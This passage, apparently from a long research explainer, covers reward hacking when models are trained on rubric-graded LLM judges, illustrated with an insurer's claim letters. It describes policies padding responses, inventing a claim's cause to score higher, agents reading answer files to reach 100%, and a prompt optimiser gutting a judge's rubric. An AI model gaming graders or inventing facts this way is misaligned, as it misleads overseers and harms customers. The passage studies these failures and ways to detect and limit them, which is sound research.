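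The insurer's hardest claims carry the same risk. If seven letters fail to explain a complicated exclusion and the eighth only appears to explain it, training strongly reinforces the eighth. But a rare good letter gets the same large advantage, and the model has the most to learn from hard claims, so the insurer can't simply drop them. It could instead use a better judge for hard claims and a cheaper one for the rest.

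For a flaw to spread, responses containing it also have to do better than the others in their group. In one run, Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that had previously come first and expected a particular flaw to replace it. The judge accepted responses with the expected flaw 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the starting policy's responses overall, so the flaw had almost no advantage and a different one spread instead. In the two runs where the researchers blocked the flaw that had come first, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Fixing one weakness in a judge may therefore delay exploitation only briefly if other weaknesses are similarly exposed.

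Exposure predicts only which flaw spreads first. Once a flaw has spread, most responses in a group earn the reward, and only something the judge accepts even more often can stand out. In six runs, another flaw took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. How often the policy produces a flaw therefore matters most early in training, and how often the judge accepts it matters more later.

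### What exposure means for rubrics

Lyu and colleagues tested one small policy on one kind of task, and they had to teach it the flaws first. Examples of the flaws made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs and a more realistic 3% to 3.8% in the runs with two flaws. Their judge also had a reference answer and gave a single verdict, whereas the insurer's judge would have no reference answer and would check several criteria.

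Not all of these differences make a rubric safer. The false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues found came from ordinary responses that only partly met a criterion, which the policy wrote without being taught to. If 20% of the insurer's early letters name a clause without explaining it and the judge accepts 30% of these, the exposure is about 15, far above the level at which flaws took hold in the mathematics experiments.

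That level doesn't apply directly here, because a false credit on one criterion adds only part of a letter's score, while a false verdict in the mathematics experiments added the whole reward. Criteria with large weights come closest to the mathematics case. For the insurer, the most dangerous mistake is probably giving credit to a letter that only seems to explain the clause, since the starting model will write many such letters and the criterion has a large weight.

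## When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can grade every criterion correctly while training makes the letters worse. Under the insurer's five criteria, a letter earns the full 12 points if it states the decision first, names the contract clause, gives the appeal deadline, uses plain words and invents nothing. A 250-word letter can do all this, but so can a 1,000-word letter that also goes through every clause about water, retells the customer's own account and adds advice on insulating pipes. Even a better judge would give both letters 12/12, although the customer who gets the long one has to find the deadline on page three.

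Training may even favour the long letter, because the insurer's rubric doesn't require letters to leave out irrelevant clauses. Suppose that when the model names only one clause, it picks the right one 60% of the time. Its short letters then average 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 10.8 points, while a letter that lists every possible clause always earns 12.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a smaller example, in which a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. It earns full marks because the rubric covers only the capital's name. Loose wording can have the same effect. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a criterion that requires a response to "consider" a patient's location when it should require asking for it. A response that merely mentions regional differences earns the credit, and changing the criterion's weight doesn't fix that.

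### Higher scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical run with the strong judge, where the judge's mistakes mattered least. The three panel models compared the trained model's responses with the starting model's on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. The same three models made both comparisons, so a weak judge can't explain the reversal.

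The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7. The last column gives the changes when the same two models answered HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
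| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Training with the strong judge raised the HealthBench score by 10.2 points, but the judges without a rubric rated the trained model's HealthBench responses slightly lower overall. A higher score on physicians' criteria therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer.

The two models were more evenly matched in science, where the model trained with the strong judge won 37.6% of comparisons without a rubric and its overall rating fell by only 0.31. With the weak judge, the rating fell by 1.65 in science and 2.26 in medicine. The stronger judge clearly helped, but even with it, the trained model wasn't preferred in either subject.

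### Why contents are easier to list than faults

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is the imbalance in their training rubrics, where presence criteria carry 90.2% of the weight and criteria for correctness or absence carry only 8.6%. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%. Faults are harder to list because an answer can be misleading, repetitive, overconfident or off the point in so many ways.

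The rubrics mostly rewarded presence criteria, and training raised the share of these that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%. The share of absence and correctness criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

To see whether coverage and errors rose together, the researchers compared each response with the average for the same prompt across eight checkpoints. Pooled results would have been misleading because hard prompts lead to both lower rubric scores and more errors. For a given prompt, responses that met more presence criteria made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false was unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01).

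This affects how to read the fall in factual correctness. The judges' instructions base that rating on the number of false claims, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. If one claim in 20 is false, a response with 20 claims contains one error and a response with 60 contains three. The rating would drop from 5 to 3 even though the share of false claims is unchanged. For the insurer, the count is the better measure because a single false promise can lead to a dispute.

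### Testing the explanation

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this cause is correlational. Coverage, length and false claims could all rise during training without any one of them causing the others. The smaller decline on HealthBench doesn't establish the cause either, because the researchers tested the same trained model on new prompts and didn't train another one on HealthBench's more balanced rubrics.

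Each setting also had only one training run. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) later trained the same starting model on the same medical collection and most of the science collection, using a different judge. When GPT-5.4 compared the results without a rubric, the trained model won only 3.1% of comparisons in medicine and 38.6% in science, so the decline is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

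A bigger concern is that the judges without a rubric are language models whose instructions also contain criteria. They have to rate conciseness and relevance, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. Ryu and colleagues used these instructions for their main results, then judged some of their models again with different ones. One model's win rate against the starting model rose from 20.7% to 88.6% for the same responses. The researchers didn't include the model trained on the ordinary rubric score in this second test, so the size of its decline remains uncertain. People didn't compare the responses in either study.

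A convincing intervention would change the reward's requirements while keeping the judge, prompts and starting model the same. Over several training runs, the trained model would have to stop losing to the starting model while keeping most of its gain in coverage. People would have to prefer the result, or at least judges whose instructions don't repeat the new requirements would.

The experiments by Ryu and colleagues meet part of this standard. The table shows medical results, where coverage is the weighted share of criteria met.

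| Reward | Coverage, % | Length, characters | Wins against starting model, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6 | 2,432 | Not applicable |
| Ordinary rubric score | 35.7 | 9,195 | 3.1 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 36.4 | 9,106 | 8.5 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 8,457 | 4.3 |
| Coverage combined with share of good sentences | 33.8 | 4,312 | 44.0 |
| Same, with a better test of which sentences are needed | 32.5 | 3,533 | 68.0 |
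| Overall comparison with the starting model | 27.5 | 3,584 | 65.4 |

Increasing the weight of the existing absence criteria hardly helped, so the 90-to-9 imbalance cannot be the whole explanation. The listed faults may not be the ones that training produced. Removing the pitfall criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* also did not lower the HealthBench score.

The two general criteria rightly required every part of a response to be necessary and every claim to be correct, but a single yes-or-no verdict on a whole response is probably too coarse. Even if each sentence has a 95% chance of being necessary, a 40-sentence response has only a 13% chance of passing. When every response in a group fails, the criterion gives GRPO no training signal. Grading each sentence separately gives partial credit, and the win rate rises to 44.0%. The method also combines coverage with the share of good sentences so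 that a high value of one can't make up for a very low value of the other, which may explain some of the improvement.

These results support a modified version of the explanation. A reward for coverage needs something to stop padding and errors, but rebalancing the list of criteria isn't enough. The 68.0% is probably too favourable, since much of what the reward trains is also in the evaluation instructions. That model also won 84.8% of comparisons under the second set of instructions, which is reassuring, though the judge was still a language model.

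### Questions that have no honest answer

A rubric can also leave out the possibility that the evidence can't answer the question. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces 169 tasks that pressure a model to draw a conclusion the supplied documents don't support. Each task has a certificate that lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and which claims it must not make.

1. A model reads the question and documents, but not the certificate, and writes a rubric.
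2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 grades this answer and a prepared honest one against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the designed answer against the certificate.

The rubric counts as exploited if the designed answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest answer. In one task, the question asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes, but the documents contain no prevention trials. On one criterion, the generated rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. The designed answer scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained that no probability could be calculated, scored 36.

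Eleven models wrote rubrics for a set of 150 tasks, and between 8% and 26% of each model's rubrics were exploited. On 45 hard tasks, which the researchers selected because rubrics from at least two of three models had failed on them, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics written from the certificates were never exploited on these 45 tasks. This shows that suitable criteria exist, but it isn't independent evidence that the criteria are right, because the final check uses the same certificates.

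More specific criteria didn't necessarily help. A generic rubric that favoured decisive answers and penalised hedging was exploited on 64% of the hard tasks, and seven of the eleven models did no better with rubrics written for each task. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from a specific criterion which false claim to make. When they told three models to make their rubrics reward faithful use of the evidence, the exploitation rates fell from 36% to 22%, 42% to 36% and 67% to 49%. The instruction may help, but only the last drop was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

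The exact exploitation rates are uncertain because they depend on which model checks the certificates. When the researchers changed only that model for one set of 45 answers and grades, the rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol and 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-flash.

The test is also harsher than ordinary training in one respect, because in ordinary training the policy doesn't read the rubric. In a smaller test without an attacker, a model wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric. Choosing the answer that scored highest on the generated rubric led to a violation in 27.8% of tasks, compared with 44.4% for a random choice. With the rubrics, all the violations came from the five tasks for which the model had written no honest answer, so the highest-scoring answer was honest whenever an honest one was available. However, a long training run tries far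 more than five answers per task, and Qin and colleagues didn't train a policy on the rubrics.

The insurer's rubric has the same gap. Suppose a claim depends on whether a pipe burst suddenly or leaked slowly, and the plumber's report hasn't arrived. An honest letter names the relevant clause in plain words, says that the insurer can't decide yet and invents nothing. It scores 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 out of 12, because it contains no decision and no appeal deadline. A letter that asserts a slow leak and refuses the claim meets all four desired criteria and scores 9. The judge is right on every criterion, but training would favour the letter that made up the cause.

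### Why mistakes about the best answers matter most

A rubric may separate poor letters from adequate ones but fail to separate adequate letters from excellent ones. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that failing to separate adequate responses from excellent ones causes most of the harm in training. They start from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which weights each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty. High-scoring responses therefore get most of the weight.

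Suppose both the score and the true quality are ranks from 0 to 1 among the starting model's responses. A response with a quality of 0.9 is better than 90% of them. If q(u) is the true quality of the response that the rubric places at rank u, the trained policy has an average quality of

∫₀¹ q(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β · (e^(1/β) − 1))

The table applies this formula to three rubrics. One ranks everything correctly, one reverses the order within the top half, and one reverses the order within the bottom half. A smaller β makes training follow the score more closely. Within each row, all three rubrics have the same KL divergence.

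| β | Correct ranking | Top half reversed | Bottom half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

When the score reverses the order of the top half of responses, quality rises and then falls as training follows the score more closely, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Mistakes in the bottom half stop mattering because the trained policy almost never writes those responses. The theory assumes that equally good responses always get equal scores, which real rubrics don't guarantee. It shows where scoring mistakes reduce quality but can't predict which mistakes a rubric will lead to.

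To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics and then refine them by looking for differences between two good responses. Some pairs came from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and some from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the version with four pairs, GPT-4.1 compared the two responses that scored highest on the current rubric in each round. In a final version, the responses came from a pool of 16 written by several strong models. The researchers then used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 health prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

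The first two results columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about which response was better. The strong pairs came from Qwen3-8B and the weaker ones from its base version. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B.

| Material for refining the rubric | Strong pairs, % | Weaker pairs, % | Health win rate, % | HealthBench, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 66.2 | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| One pair, weaker model | 42.2 | 67.9 | 22.4 | 29.1 |
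| One pair, stronger model | 45.8 | 66.7 | 26.5 | 31.6 |
| Four pairs, stronger model | 49.2 | 68.9 | 31.4 | 33.5 |
| Four pairs, several strong models | 47.9 | 69.8 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

The 40.3% accuracy is below chance because ties counted as mistakes, so it mainly shows that the original rubrics often gave two strong responses the same score. Refinement improved accuracy more on the strong pairs than on the weaker ones, and the trained models improved too. In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics maintained their performance much longer.

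This supports the theory but doesn't prove it. The rubrics in the last row were slightly less accurate on strong pairs than those in the row above, yet they produced the better policy. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so the win rates may partly reflect its preferences. HealthBench is a better check because physicians wrote its criteria, and the gain there was about five points. But HealthBench mostly rewards coverage, so the gain doesn't show that the refined rubrics prevent padding.

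The insurer could refine its rubric by comparing two letters that both score 12/12. The customer might prefer one because it is shorter or kinder.

### Tone and tact

Some preferences may be hard to put into criteria, but it is worth trying because many that seem impossible to write down just haven't been written down yet. A claims handler who finds a letter cold can often say why. For example, the letter might open with a clause number, tell the customer "you failed to maintain the pipe" and give no name to call. The insurer can turn each complaint into a criterion, apply it to every letter and correct it later. A contractor's preference label might reflect the same coldness, but it wouldn't identify the cause.

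A criterion can also be broad. "Would a customer who has just lost their kitchen feel blamed?" isn't objective, but a judge may still answer it sensibly because it has learned from a lot of human writing and probably from human preferences too. Constitutional AI used similarly broad principles, and crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful.

The argument against adding criteria for tact is that they describe its signs, which a policy can learn to produce without being tactful. If the rubric requires sympathy, every letter may open with the same sentence of condolence. Bai and colleagues saw something like this when too much training led their policy to add stock reassurances. The right tone also depends on the situation. A paragraph of sympathy suits a family whose home has flooded, but would sound absurd to someone with a cracked phone screen. Adding exceptions for every situation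 would make the rubric longer without teaching the policy which one applies to a new claim.

The usual rules for writing criteria make tone harder to include. Zhang and colleagues tell their rubric writer to use objective criteria. Their example of a criterion that is too vague is "the response must be accurate", and "the letter is tactful" would be too vague for the same reason. When a model sorted the refinements to their health rubrics by type, only 0.5% concerned communication or tone, while 16.7% required the response to state or justify something explicitly. In the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, style and communication made up 11.3% of the weight, but responses met these criteria only slightly more often after training (54.2% before, 59.9% after).

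An overall comparison might capture tone better, because the judge can respond to the whole letter. Ryu and colleagues trained a model on such comparisons and got a win rate of 65.4%, although coverage was well below what it was with the ordinary rubric score. This is only indirect evidence, because their judge's instructions named coverage, necessity and correctness, but not tone. None of these studies measured tact, so the argument for an overall comparison rests mostly on reasoning.

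Criteria can probably prevent recognisable rudeness, such as blaming the customer or burying a refusal in jargon. They are less likely to produce a letter that suits a particular person's loss. The insurer could test this by asking several claims handlers to choose the kinder letter in pairs where both letters score 12/12. If the handlers mostly agree, the rubric is missing something they can recognise. One handler could then try to write it down as a criterion, which would be worth adding only if it predicted the handlers' choices on new pairs.

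## How to detect and limit these failures without labels

A measure that catches the judge's mistakes may do nothing about faults the rubric leaves out. The insurer therefore needs several measures, applied before, during and after training.

### Testing the judge on known faults

The insurer can start by measuring exposure, which combines how often the starting model's letters contain a flaw with how often the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues estimated how often each flaw occurred from 4,000 responses, about 5% as many as one of their training runs generated. They measured how often a judge accepted each flaw by giving the judge flawed answers to 471 problems.

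The insurer could have a strong model write good letters and then damage them, for example by deleting the explanation of a clause but leaving its number. Because the insurer knows what is missing, it knows what verdict the judge should give without human labels. A strong model can then estimate how many of the starting model's letters have the same fault.

The evidence for this measure is good but narrow. Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions before ten of their runs. In nine, they correctly predicted both which flaw would spread first and the range of steps in which it would take hold. But the test covers only the flaws on the insurer's list, and it doesn't predict which flaws will spread later or identify what the rubric omits.

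### Attacking the rubric before training

The RubricArmor method, which Yang and colleagues present in *Rubric Armor*, looks for omissions by having a language model write bad responses that score full marks. In the insurer's case, each round would work like this:

1. An attacking model reads the rubric and writes a letter that meets every criterion but fails the customer in some serious way. It also describes the fault.
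2. The training judge grades the letter. The attack continues only if the letter gets full marks.
3. Another model call, which includes neither the rubric nor the scores, decides whether the fault is real and serious.
4. If it is, a model revises the rubric. The letter must now fail at least one criterion, and a final review checks that the other valid requirements are still there.

The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three consecutive rounds pass without an accepted revision. An attack on the insurer's rubric might produce the letter that lists every clause about water. The repair might then add the criterion "names only clauses that affect this decision".

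Across nine sets of response pairs, the repaired rubrics identified the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing a response that contained them, so asking a model to criticise its own rubric is a poor substitute for writing such responses. The repaired rubrics also stayed short, growing on one benchmark from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7.

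Repairing a rubric can also make a cheap judge more accurate than a more expensive one. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o-mini reached 71.5% with the repaired rubrics, while GPT-4.1 reached 65.6% with the original ones. The insurer would pay for the repair once but for a more expensive judge at every training step, so it should probably repair the rubric first.

The benefit in training was smaller. Qwen2.5-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.9% to 33.6% with repaired rubrics and to 30.2% with the original ones. For Qwen3-4B, the difference between the two sets of rubrics was only 0.7 points. The repaired rubrics led to somewhat better responses, but this is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because win rates don't measure how often the policies exploited the judge.

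The main weakness is that one language model acts as the attacker, the critic and the repairer, so a fault it doesn't detect will survive every round. The attacks also target serious failures, so they may miss a letter that is slightly too long or slightly cold, even though training can make every letter a little longer at each step.

Repairing thousands of prompt-specific rubrics would take a lot of work, even though the repair process stops early for more than half the prompts. The insurer uses the same five criteria for every letter, so it could look for ways to exploit them on 30 claims and combine the repairs.

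### Using programs where possible

A script can check that a letter has the right claim number and sum, cites only clauses that exist in the contract, gives an appeal date and stays under 400 words. These checks take almost no compute. The word limit is a crude but useful way to reduce padding, which the original rubric didn't address. It is also safer to let a script veto a letter than to let a judge do so, because the script makes far fewer mistakes on such simple facts. However, a script can't tell whether the cited clause is the right one.

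*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) recommends that a program's rejection always override a language model's approval. The paper is one engineer's account of systems that rewrite prompts to raise a judge's score. These systems don't change a model's weights, but they can exploit a bad score in much the same way as fine-tuning.

In one case, the system replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. Human scores tended to be close to 3, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken prompt. The insurer could create a similar problem if its software gave half marks whenever it couldn't read the judge's reply. Training would then favour letters that produced unreadable replies over letters that the judge graded as poor. The software should instead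 rerun the judge or discard the group.

Wahi also recommends adding a test case that no honest answer can pass. In one set of 47 cases, agents scored 100% by reading answers left in their files. One case was accidentally impossible to pass honestly, so the perfect score exposed the cheating. Without access to those files, the agents passed 68% of the cases.

The insurer could monitor the model using a claim whose plumber's report is missing, with a criterion that the letter must give the report's date. If the judge starts marking letters as meeting this criterion, either the model is making up dates or the judge is crediting dates that aren't in the letters. The insurer must keep this criterion out of the reward, or training will teach the model to invent a date.

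### Hiding some of the criteria

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the shortcut less reliable by removing a random share of the criteria each time. It always keeps at least three, and it scores all the responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that GRPO can compare them fairly. The judge already grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no judge calls.

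Suppose one letter is 3 points above its group's mean because of a single criterion, and another is 3 points above because of three criteria that contribute one point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both leads average 1.5 points. But the first letter's lead is always either 3 or 0, with a standard deviation of 1.5, while the other's has a standard deviation of only 0.87. In general, if f is the share of hidden criteria, the variance is

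f(1 − f) · (sum of the squared contributions of the criteria)

A lead that depends on one criterion is therefore a noisier training signal, which should slow the learning of tricks that exploit a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation of their results. The same reasoning applies to a deserved lead, such as when only one letter names the right clause.

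They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the results on separate benchmarks. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench-Hard (medicine) and ResearchQA (science). "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria hidden | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
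| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria made the decline smaller but didn't prevent it. In science, the ordinary run peaked ten points above the late average of the run with half the criteria hidden. Stopping at the right time therefore helps more than hiding criteria, which is most useful to a team that might miss the peak. Hiding 60% of the criteria lowered the late medical score by half a point compared with hiding none. Each setting had only one run, so the small medical differences could be due to chance.

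The same experiments suggest that concentrating the reward on a few criteria can hurt performance. POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the responses differ, had a medical score of 27.0 late in training, below the ordinary run. The experiments didn't include *Focal Reward*, which adjusts the weights differently.

Dropout works less well when criteria overlap. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout and each is hidden independently with a 50% chance, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout, which hides or keeps all three together, raises this to 50%. It improved the checking judge's scores in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

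The insurer should never hide the criterion that forbids invented claims. Without it, the letter that promises a hotel would meet every remaining criterion and get the highest score in its group. Dropout also can't reveal what the rubric omits, because it only changes how often training uses the existing criteria.

### Adding criteria as the letters change

New faults can appear after the insurer has written its rubric. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) look for them at every training step. They pair eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version, and a language model turns the differences into new criteria. They remove duplicates and add about eight criteria to the original rubric before calculating the rewards.

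In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric requires only that the answer mention limewater turning milky. One answer usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an unnecessary remark about solubility. Both get full marks until comparing them produces criteria that separate them.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. The error in the training update is at most

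(typical size of an update signal) · (total absolute weight of the missing criteria)

where the error is the distance between the update from the incomplete rubric and the update from a complete one. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. But the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there and has the right weight, so it gives no assurance about a bad criterion that a model adds by mistake.

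The method improved results by up to 8% over training on the original rubrics alone. People wrote those rubrics, which averaged 10 criteria for general prompts and 18 for expert ones. The insurer's rubric is much shorter, so new criteria might help it more, but a model would also have fewer human-written criteria to build on.

With 32 claims per step, the insurer would need 256 calls to compare letters and 32 to remove duplicates. Grading the letters already takes 256 calls, so the total would roughly double. The earlier model would also have to write 256 letters for comparison. The method can't find faults that both versions of the model share.

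*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) revises rubrics while training an 8-billion-parameter model to search for information and write research reports. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a permanent set of criteria from search results. During training, GPT-4.1 reads all the responses to a question and adds criteria that reward new strengths or penalise new faults. For example, when the model being trained copies passages word for word, which makes its citations look more precise, a new criterion can penalise the copying.

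To limit the amount of judging, the method discards added criteria that give every response the same score. From the rest, it keeps a fixed number whose scores vary most. It would therefore drop a criterion against copying once no response copied, and copying could return unless GPT-4.1 noticed it again. It would also drop the criterion if every response copied, although GRPO couldn't learn from it then anyway.

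The model's average score on four research benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6 after reinforcement learning. This is a large gain, but it includes the effects of separate rewards for format, searching and citations. The final run also took 27,000 GPU hours, far more than the insurer is likely to use for letters.

A changing rubric makes the reward hard to interpret, because the same letter might score 0.8 one week and 0.6 the next. Rezaei and colleagues therefore measured progress on held-out prompts with a fixed rubric, and the insurer should do the same.

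### Better judges and more judges

A stronger judge reduces false credits, but using it for every letter is expensive. The checking judge in the dropout experiments cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge. If the insurer used it on one training step's worth of letters every 20 steps, it would cost about as much as the training judge.

Another option is to use two cheap judges and credit a criterion only when both agree that it is met. If each judge wrongly credits a criterion 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, this lowers the rate to 1%. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the rate is 5%. The second case is more realistic, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that weak and strong judges tend to make the same kinds of mistake.

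Requiring two judges to agree before giving credit would probably block few deserved credits. In the breakdown by criterion in *Rubric Dropout*, GPT-4o-mini denied credit for at most 3.1% of criteria that the stronger judge would have credited, so nearly all its mistakes gave the response too much credit. However, these experiments didn't test training with this requirement.

A judge may also improve if it has to explain its verdict before giving it. In one of Wahi's tests, this change alone raised exact agreement with reference scores from 23 of 54 (42.6%) to 28 of 54 (51.9%), after four rounds of rewriting the rubric hadn't helped. A difference of five matches is weak evidence, but the change takes little extra work.

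None of this helps with an incomplete rubric.

### Deciding when to stop

A KL penalty can't distinguish an improvement from an exploit. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had much the same effect as stopping training early. The *Autorubric* run got worse even though its measured KL divergence stayed tiny.

To stop training at the right time, the insurer needs a measure that falls when the letters get worse. The training judge's score is useless for this because it was highest at or just before the end of all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. A stronger judge can find the point where the letters are best, but running it repeatedly gets expensive.

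Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure called the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. Every 25 steps, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then measure how likely the same policy would be to write those responses with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average of [log π(response | prompt) − log π(response | prompt, rubric)]

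Both log-probabilities are averages per token, so long responses don't count more than short ones. Suppose the policy gives the tokens of a letter a typical probability of 0.60 with the rubric in its context and 0.50 without it. The gap is log(0.50/0.60), or about −0.18. If the probabilities later become 0.58 and 0.55, the gap shrinks to about −0.05. The policy then writes much as it would with the rubric in its context, which is the goal of training.

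If the policy starts to exploit the judge instead, its ordinary letters may become less like those it would write after reading the rubric, and the gap would widen again. This would explain the results with the weak judge, where the gap was closest to zero in the middle of training and then levelled off or widened. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the reference panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two measures that rise quickly and then level off will be strongly correlated. The timing of the peak matters more, and an error of 100 steps is large in a run of about 450. Each setting had only one training run, although 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies showed the same pattern.

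The gap also can't reveal what the rubric omits, because it follows the scores of a panel that used the same rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving even though the panel, when judging without the rubric, preferred the starting model's responses.

The insurer needs the fine-tuned model's token probabilities, which it has if it trains the model itself. Each check requires 3,000 letters and two probability calculations per letter. The insurer could use fewer claims, and it could save the model at every check so that it can go back to the best version.

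### Reading the training logs

Comparing an early batch of letters with a late one may make a change obvious. In the science run without dropout, the late responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit. The insurer can track length and repeated phrases with almost no effort.

Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent to make such comparisons. It reads the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate record of the bonus they added in CHERRL, their test environment. It compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut, counts how often that shortcut occurs, and narrows down when it began to spread.

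The agent detected hacking in all six exploited runs. Its estimate of the starting step was off by 4 to 16 steps in five of them and by 82 in the sixth, where the shortcut spread slowly. Simpler monitors that looked at one step at a time missed the hacking in three runs. General coding agents found it in every run but estimated the starting step less accurately.

These results are encouraging, but each run had one large, artificial bias. A real judge has many small biases that may change the letters together. All six runs contained hacking, so they also can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent doesn't correct the problem it finds, so someone still has to change the judge or the rubric.

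The agent might notice padding that the rubric permits, because it can see the letters. But Wang and colleagues tested only whether it could find exploited biases in the judge.

### Comparing letters without the rubric

After training, the insurer should compare the new letters with the starting model's letters, using judges that have no rubric and come from model families not used in training. This comparison is the best automatic test for what a rubric omits, and Mahmoud and colleagues found their reversal with one like it.

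With 300 claims, three judges and both orders, the comparison takes 1,800 calls, about as many as seven training steps. The insurer should also try different instructions for the judges, since the instructions strongly affected win rates in Ryu and colleagues' experiments. If the new letters win under one set of instructions and lose under another, the insurer should let people decide.

### How much a small human check can show

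People can check a random sample of the criteria that the judge marked as met. Suppose a claims handler checks 60 of them and finds no mistakes. If the judge's true error rate on these criteria were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^60. That chance is 5% when p is 4.9%, so the insurer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. When a sample contains no mistakes, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items checked, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 items.

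One mistake among the 60 raises the limit to nearly 8%. The insurer should take each of the 60 criteria from a different letter, because criteria from the same letter may share a problem. It should also use letters from the end of training, because the error rate may have changed since the beginning. A clean result gives no evidence about faults that no criterion covers.

To measure a judge's overall agreement with people, the insurer also has to include the criteria it marked as unmet. If the judge agrees with a handler on 90% of 200 randomly chosen verdicts, the margin of error is

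1.96 · √(0.9 · 0.1 / 200) = 0.042

or about four percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 86% and 94%. Halving the margin takes four times as many verdicts.

These calculations fail if the insurer uses the same items to improve the judge and to test it. Wahi tuned a judge of software quality until it matched human scores on 80% of 15 code directories. On the full set of 54, it matched human scores on only 51.9%.

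A sample of 15 is so small that, even without tuning, 12 matches would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%. Tuning made the result more misleading, because Wahi had chosen a prompt that did well on those directories. But the judge's errors may not explain the whole drop. People had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated on their scores had labelled the other 39. The insurer should keep some human verdicts unused until the judge's instructions are final.

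### A procedure for the insurer

The insurer can combine these measures in the following order. The numbers of human judgments are suggestions based on the calculations above.

| When | What to do | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Write programmed checks, including a word limit | None |
| Before training | Attack and repair the rubric on 30 claims, then have handlers read 30 letters that still get full marks | 30 letters, high value |
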